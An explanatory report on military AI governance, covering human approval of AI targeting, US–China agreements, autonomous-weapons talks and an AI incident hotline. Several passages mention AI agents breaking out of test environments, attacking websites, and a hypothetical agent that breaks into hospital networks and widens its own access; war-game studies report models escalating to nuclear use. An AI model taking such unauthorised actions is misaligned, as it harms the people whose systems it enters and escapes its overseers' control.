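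Anthropic's refusal achieved little as a check on the government. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff at a company meeting that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether a particular military operation was good or bad, according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quotes. Anthropic was in General Xu's position because its customer could replace it. It suffered less than he did, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

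The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. If those employees had persuaded their companies to insist on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternatives.

Whether a company should have this kind of influence is a separate question. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Michael made a similar complaint on television in November, when he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development,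 according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits the California court found still in dispute.

Thayer has a point about democracy, since nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might impose conditions that served a foreign investor or a political party. A soldier may refuse an order because it is plainly criminal, but Anthropic was refusing uses that might be legal. Still, a company that states its conditions openly before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the Pentagon could have done that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but objected to the punishment, which discourages the next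 company from speaking up about a danger it knows better than its customer does.

The Washington ruling could also create a problem for law-following AI. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon might treat a model trained to refuse illegal orders as a supply chain risk, at least when Pentagon lawyers considered the orders lawful. Congress could prevent this by requiring such training in government systems. It could also pass laws limiting AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind every supplier equally. A soldier ordered to break those limits could then refuse because the order was unlawful, which is a much firmer ground than a clause in a software contract.

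## Human approval of military decisions made with AI

Most proposed limits on autonomous weapons concern what a person has to do before the weapon fires. Human approval requires a person to authorise an action that an AI system proposes. Soldiers and diplomats often call this having a "human in the loop", but that phrase can refer to three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
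|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses the target and orders the attack, perhaps with a machine's help | No attack |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each attack that the machine proposes | No attack |
| Interruption | Watches, and can stop an attack that the machine has started | The attack goes ahead |

If an operator is confused, asleep or cut off from the weapon, an attack that they must select or approve is prevented by default, but one that they can only interrupt goes ahead. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles unless the crew interrupts it. This is sensible because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to act, but it would be much less sensible for a drone hunting people in a town.

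Human involvement can also be weaker than any of these. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes weapons that an operator activates and that then pick and attack targets by themselves. The operator may not know what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

### What makes approval more than a formality

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that its analysts examined every target independently. If the officer was right, people approved almost every strike without exercising their own judgement.

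An approver needs time, which is the most obvious requirement. The approver also needs information from a source other than the machine, because a screen that shows only the machine's conclusion gives no sign when that conclusion is wrong. The approver must be competent to interpret that information and free to say no. If a commander treats every rejected target as a delay, approvers will soon learn not to reject many.

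More staff can often solve a lack of time for human review. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian. If a careful review took ten minutes, 1,000 reviews would take 167 hours, which 14 people could cover in one 12-hour shift each. Even half an hour per target would need only 42 people. An army fighting at this speed could therefore have people properly review and approve most planned strikes.

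Armies are tending to use fewer people for targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University wrote in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. She compared its targeting cell of about 20 people with one of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Missile defence is a harder case, because adding staff does not delay an incoming missile's arrival.

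### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to his description, quoted in a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

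Under these wordings, governments promise different levels of human involvement. If humans must take part in every military decision, someone has to consider every strike. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could meet the requirement by ordering an offensive, and software could then choose all 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the three wordings specifies whether the human must choose an action, approve it or only have the chance to interrupt it. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained which operations count as "major".

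The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. In the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military operations. This doesn't contradict Bessent. American diplomats at a weapons conference in Geneva that week also said that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, Antena 3 reports. The presidents very probably did discuss it, but a Chinese officer could not look up what his government had promised.

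Xi had made a narrower and firmer commitment two years earlier. In November 2024, he and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the agreement, and the Chinese government's summary repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. It has no provision for verification either, but it covers a single decision, and both governments put it in writing. Singer thinks they could agree easily because neither leader would ever have considered giving up that control.

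The 2026 understanding is more ambitious because it covers activities that both armies want to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He welcomes the principle but warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends unless governments define which decisions people must make.

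### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though it is often read that way. A commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding to send the weapon to a particular area for a particular hour.

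A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts some human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people dispute which weapons the directive covers because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

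American planners expect to rely less on human approval in future. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. In current practice, according to the doctrine, "a human initiates actions", but a new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes another line, that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

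The official and the chapter may both be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But if humans went from initiating actions to monitoring them, their role would shift towards interrupting them, which would be compatible with at least one of Bessent's wordings. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

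Congress has been slightly more definite about nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section carries no penalty. It protects the steps after the president decides, but barely addresses the information he relied on. For other weapons, Congress mainly requires the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, and must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and protect soldiers' skills as they come to depend on AI, but neither had passed by late November, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

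### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible set of rules. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that these include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the laws of war. His remarks are in an automatic transcript from the United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

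The agreement is weaker than it sounds. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) had called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which already left plenty of room for interpretation. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. All of these governments might accept a weapon that its operator can only interrupt.

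The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a year of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned to spend five years drafting them (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

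In 2026, delegates to UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote the month before. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). A binding treaty remains possible, as Nakamitsu says, but any government that objected in 2026 can object again in 2028.

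Antena 3 lists China among the states that were willing to consider a new protocol. This looks generous compared with the American position, but China may be agreeing to very little. Its 2018 paper for the same talks defined the weapons in question as having all of five features, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside rules based on that definition.

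States that want a treaty could write one without the others, as a group of states did for cluster munitions in 2008. Objectors could not block it, but it would not bind governments that stayed out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the cluster munitions treaty.

### When people approved the wrong target

Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their link to headquarters was not fully working, so they had little information besides Patriot's classification. They fired and killed the jet's two airmen.

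On 2 April another Patriot unit classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. The officer thought firing would require a separate approval, but by then his crew could only have interrupted the launch.

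A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. The panel wanted operators to have more control. But Patriot had also successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and slower procedures might have let some through.

The panel noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the main fighting. If Patriot had mistaken one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the system was right 9,999 times out of 10,000 would have been far too confident in each alert.

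Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite conflicting evidence, though accepting it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a machine correctly tells friend from enemy 99% of the time, a trained officer does so 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree with the machine right in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of all cases, and with the officer right in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%. The officer should therefore expect to be wrong in 11 of every 12 disagreements. But if he always defers, his approval prevents none of the machine's mistakes, even when his own judgment is correct. An army that wants him to overrule the machine when they disagree has to give him information the machine lacks, or tell him that wrongly shooting is much worse than wrongly holding fire.

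In an experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries would defer to advice. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence also affected how much they relied on the advice.

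Most participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody could die if they were wrong, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an air-defence unit. But the pattern is still a warning to armies that a short introductory course could make cautious beginners overconfident. Officers would need longer training, including practice with systems that fail, before their approval was much of a safeguard.

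The USS Vincennes case mostly shows a crew misreporting correct computer data, though it is often cited as an example of automation bias. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and some identified it as a fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

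Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. A better display of the aircraft's altitude might also have helped. A person approved the attack with little time to decide, and correct independent information was available, but the people who relayed it misreported it. If the crew had trusted the machine more, the passengers might have lived. Human approval can add mistakes as well as catch them, and a government that requires it for every defensive shot may sometimes kill people whom the machine would not have fired on.

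### Language models in war games

The machines in these incidents classified objects in the sky. Language models can also recommend what a government should do next, and researchers have tested them in simulated international crises.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulation where a single model controlled all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a quiet one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each country could negotiate, trade, arm, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often in ways that were hard to predict, and several built up arms even from the quiet start. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, whose written explanation for one nuclear attack included "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks were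 rare.

These models are now obsolete, but newer ones were not peaceful either. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each leading a nuclear power. The 95% figure that Singer discusses comes from this study. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for use against military targets in the region. Full nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or made a major concession, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

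Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. In 2025 a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, asked seven models questions based on 400 scenarios and found large differences between them. For example, Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

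There are good reasons not to read Payne's result as a forecast. A game with a winner and a range of increasingly severe nuclear options encourages players to escalate. Models are also trained on many novels and strategy papers in which crises get worse, and they may treat the game as another such story. Human players also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than any leader has since 1945. Payne's models had full control of their countries, whereas a real ministry would more likely ask a model to summarise reports or draft options. Running more than the 21 games in the study would not solve these problems.

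The effect of deadlines is more worrying than the 95% figure. A ministry could test a model for months in calm conditions, find it cautious, and then rely on it in a real crisis, when deadlines might change its behavior. Two advisers on the same staff could also get opposite recommendations if they used different models.

### Who writes the options

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that such studies test something no leader would do. Besides his points about politicians' self-confidence, he observes that AI helps armies find hidden, moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are meant for large targets, most of which planners chose long ago. He adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI at least almost all the time, so an elected leader who proposed letting AI make the launch decision might soon lose office.

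This is convincing about the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, publicly took the same position in 2024, saying that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The first half of his statement matters more, because it means AI would help prepare what the president sees.

Singer worries about this too. He reports that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, and that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would not have time to reconsider in this way. If software had summarized the attack and put the options in order, it might have largely determined his choice, even though he made it himself and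 no rule had been broken.

Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and a real surprise attack comes on one day in a million. About 99% of the system's alarms will then be false. A person who remembers how rare such attacks are can catch false alarms from even a very accurate system, as Petrov did in 1983. But if an AI system merges the satellite and radar reports into one confidently worded paragraph, an officer reading it cannot easily tell whether the two sensors disagreed. The American practice of comparing infrared satellites with ground radars works only if somebody sees both reports. Nuclear commands could preserve this check by keeping at least one route from the sensors to the president that does not use AI.

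Human approval mainly protects against machines that err or act against their operators' wishes. Its value depends on what the approver can learn from sources outside the machine. In a nuclear alarm, one of the few such sources is the government that has supposedly attacked, if a leader can reach it in time and believes its answer. Human approval does least against a leader who wants to commit a crime, because he is the one who approves. It does not stop terrorists either. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons.

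## Hotlines and incident channels between governments

A hotline is a standing direct link between the leaders or armed forces of two states for use in a crisis. The United States has kept one with Moscow since 1963 for nuclear alarms and other emergencies. An incident channel has the narrower purpose of letting one government notify another of a serious accident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI.

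Leaders can use a direct line to explain a troop movement that looks like an attack, warn a rival about a danger that neither of them intended, or negotiate a way out of a crisis. If war has begun, they can use it to agree on limits on the fighting and then on a ceasefire. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of such a line, particularly emphasized its use in ending wars, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). He expected that two governments that had stumbled into a nuclear war would badly want to stop it but might have no way to tell each other.

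A channel can help only if the link works, somebody with authority answers, the message is believable and there is still time to act on it. The link can fail even after governments have bought the equipment. In 1965, for example, a Finnish farmer accidentally cut the line between Washington and Moscow with his plough.

### The line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Khrushchev offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev sent a second letter demanding that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess what had changed in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, was sending his own reports by commercial telegram. *The U.S. and China Need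 an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes him recalling that he prayed the messenger would not stop on the way.

American diplomats proposed a direct line to Moscow in December 1962, the Soviet government accepted in April, and the link opened on 30 August 1963. It carried typed messages between teletype machines and had no telephone. Written messages gave leaders time to read and consult before they answered, and reduced the risk that an interpreter would mistranslate a word under pressure.

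The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 20 messages on their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers watching the American fleet might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

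Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria within hours. He warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast in response. Israel had captured the Golan Heights by then and was ready to stop, so nobody knows how much the messages contributed to the ceasefire.

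Miller concludes that the hotline briefly made the crisis worse. That seems fair, but the threat was also useful, because Johnson learned from it within hours how seriously Moscow took the Israeli advance. He might otherwise have learned this from a Soviet deployment. The hotline could not make either leader conciliatory or ensure that they used it, and neither did in the weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent a message on the hotline "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

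The hotline's speed also had a drawback. Miller cites research on the 1967 war which found that leaders overlooked the results of an important meeting between diplomats because the hotline messages had overtaken it. Neither government has published a complete list of its uses of the hotline, so the hotline's overall record is hard to judge.

### Routine contact

Later agreements gave officers and officials a larger role. In 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline in urgent cases. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with harassment and occasional collisions between warships. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and the two navies met every year to review their complaints. Admirals could then handle a captain's mistake between themselves, without a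 head of state having to defend it in public.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers followed in 1987. These offices in Washington and Moscow have staff on duty around the clock and exchange notices of missile launches and other information that arms control agreements require. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile, capable of carrying nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Although relations with the United States were terrible, Russia sent notice through its centre about half an hour before the launch.

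Regular use probably explains much of this resilience. Staff who exchange routine notices every week know that the link works, who is at the other end and what a normal message looks like. They also don't need a president's permission to send a notice.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have several direct lines. They agreed on a link between their presidents in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a line for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) compares these arrangements with what happened in crises.

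| Year | Event | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them |
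| 2020 | Chinese commanders feared an American attack before the US election | A Chinese general accepted General Mark Milley's assurances by telephone |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory | The defence minister refused Austin's call |

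*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes a slightly worse record. They write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. That is fine for a planned conversation between ministers but useless during a missile alert. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines had rung "endlessly in empty rooms".

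Chinese officials don't answer partly because they object to American warships and spy planes operating near their coast, and they think a line for smoothing over accidents makes such patrols easier to continue. The title of Freeman and McFarland's article expresses this view, which likens a hotline to a seatbelt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. Beijing would prefer that the United States reduce the number of crises by respecting what China calls its core interests, which include Taiwan. When China refused Austin's call in 2023, its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking.

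Governments can also benefit from staying silent in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would sacrifice some of both. A weaker state may also prefer to leave a stronger one unsure of what it will do. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could talk freely because it was roughly as strong as the United States, while China is weaker.

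The structure of the Chinese government also slows replies. According to Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy whom Mishra (2024) interviewed in *China*, hotline messages generally go to a telecommunications office in the leadership's compound in Beijing. Staff there reportedly decide which military body should receive defence messages. No official then wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a position, and junior officials who talked to foreigners beforehand could face charges of foreign influence. The room Campbell described as empty may therefore be staffed by people who are not allowed to answer.

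These explanations make Beijing's behaviour easier to predict but not much safer. Freeman and McFarland contrast 2020, when Chinese commanders thought an attack might be imminent and welcomed reassurance, with 2023, when Beijing was angry about an event that was already over. Chinese leaders seem to answer when they want information and stay silent when they mostly want to show displeasure. Washington has ignored messages too. In 1950 Beijing warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, and American officials never asked whether it was serious.

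None of the unanswered calls led to a war. Silence may be less dangerous than it looks, but these crises also allowed days or weeks for a solution. In 2001 China held the spy plane's crew for 11 days while diplomats negotiated the wording of an American letter of regret. An AI agent that was already spreading would continue to spread during such negotiations.

### What the two governments agreed about AI

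In 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The incident channel resulted from Xi's return visit to Washington in September.

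In a fact sheet on the night of 25 September, the White House wrote that the United States and China had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is that they "agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November. Both put these promises in writing, in matching terms, unlike the understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described two months later.

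The two governments wanted somewhat different things from the channel. Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese officials wanted more than warnings, and foreign minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). When a reporter suggested that the channel mostly reflected American thinking, a Chinese spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*).

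Notification itself does have Chinese support, though. Li Yan (李豔), who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, argues in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that China and the United States could build a system for warning each other of risks and reporting safety incidents. One reason she gives is that models have broken out of their test environments, so the American incidents of 2026 evidently drew attention in Beijing.

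On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier said future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

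Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, days after Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Apparently, neither government had announced by early December that the incident channel was open.

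Neither the United States nor China has published a notification threshold, the agreed level of severity at which an incident must be reported. La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026) reports that Washington had not disclosed who would staff the channel or how quickly they would have to respond. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would also have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Neither has announced what the companies must supply.

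Experts have suggested very different thresholds for sending a notice. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into a website or other internet resource without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese health-statistics portal instead of an Australian one, Triolo's threshold would have required a notice, and the other two probably would not have. Triolo's threshold would catch warning signs early, but it could also produce dozens of notices about trivial break-ins, each slightly embarrassing to the government that sent it.

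### Proposals for a working channel

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because governments often suspend military contacts during disputes. In the United States, the State Department could take the lead, since it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could provide technical help with the channel. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Technical staff on each side would understand the message without first referring it to political leaders.

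The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about incidents. Officials would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. It would cover incidents that neither government wants, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and terrorists or thieves getting hold of a model. Other channels would handle attacks by a state. The two sides would exchange messages regularly, even when nothing was wrong, to keep the staff and equipment ready.

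Karson and Koh also propose three tiers to determine when and how officials would use the channel. The tiers distinguish between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. For example, staff might exchange a monthly note about new kinds of failure, send a formal notice when an agent has crossed a border, and stay in continuous contact while an agent is still doing damage. Staff could then report a minor break-in without alarming a minister.

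In a companion proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren place the channel inside a broader standing dialogue, where officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the US-China talks on maritime safety, which began in 1998, and they find that such talks last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. This holds only up to a point, since China cancelled the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and they did not resume until 2024.

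Civilian hosts offer a channel only limited protection from politics. After the Pelosi visit, China also suspended talks on climate change and drugs, and in 2001 its foreign ministry kept the American ambassador waiting. Karson and Koh acknowledge that no US-China channel is immune to political disruption. The most useful small improvement may be a text line that lets staff confirm receipt of a message without replying to it, an idea Freeman and McFarland take from Ruhl. A junior Chinese official could confirm receipt without taking a position, and the sender would at least know that someone had read the warning.

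Excluding attacks by states makes sense because no government will report its own attack, but it is harder to put into practice. The victim most needs the channel in the first hours after an incident, when it often cannot tell an accident from an attack.

### A warning from a company to a hospital

Suppose an American company's AI agent is gathering data on medical supplies. It breaks into a network shared by 12 hospitals in a Chinese city, changes the access settings to reach more files, and locks staff out of patients' records. Hospital staff know within minutes that the network is down, but not why. The table traces the warning that the company should send.

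| Step | Well prepared | Badly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| The company works out that its own agent is responsible | 2 hours | 4 days |
| It tells an American agency | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Agency staff read the report and check it | 1 hour | 36 hours |
| American officials agree to notify China | 3 hours | 2 days |
| The message crosses, and a Chinese official acknowledges it | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Chinese officials pass it to engineers at the hospitals | 2 hours | 2 days |
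| Total | 10 hours | 13 days |

The well-prepared times and both two-day delays are guesses. The other long delays have precedents. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to discover that its own agents were the attackers. New York's new law gives companies three days to report, Australian officials left OpenAI's email unopened for almost 36 hours, and the American ambassador waited 12 hours in 2001.

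If the hospitals can manage with paper records for a day before patients begin to die from delays in treatment, the warning that takes ten hours arrives in time and the one that takes 13 days is useless. The channel between the governments accounts for very little of this difference. Making it instantaneous would save one hour in the faster case and half a day in the slower one. Most of the delay comes from the time the company takes to learn what its agent has done and the time officials take to decide whether to warn the other government.

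American officials could delay the message for understandable reasons. Lawyers might worry that it admits liability, and intelligence officers might want to study the software flaw before telling China about it. The White House might prefer to wait until after a summit. In China, the message could reach the right building quickly but go unanswered until a senior leader approved a response.

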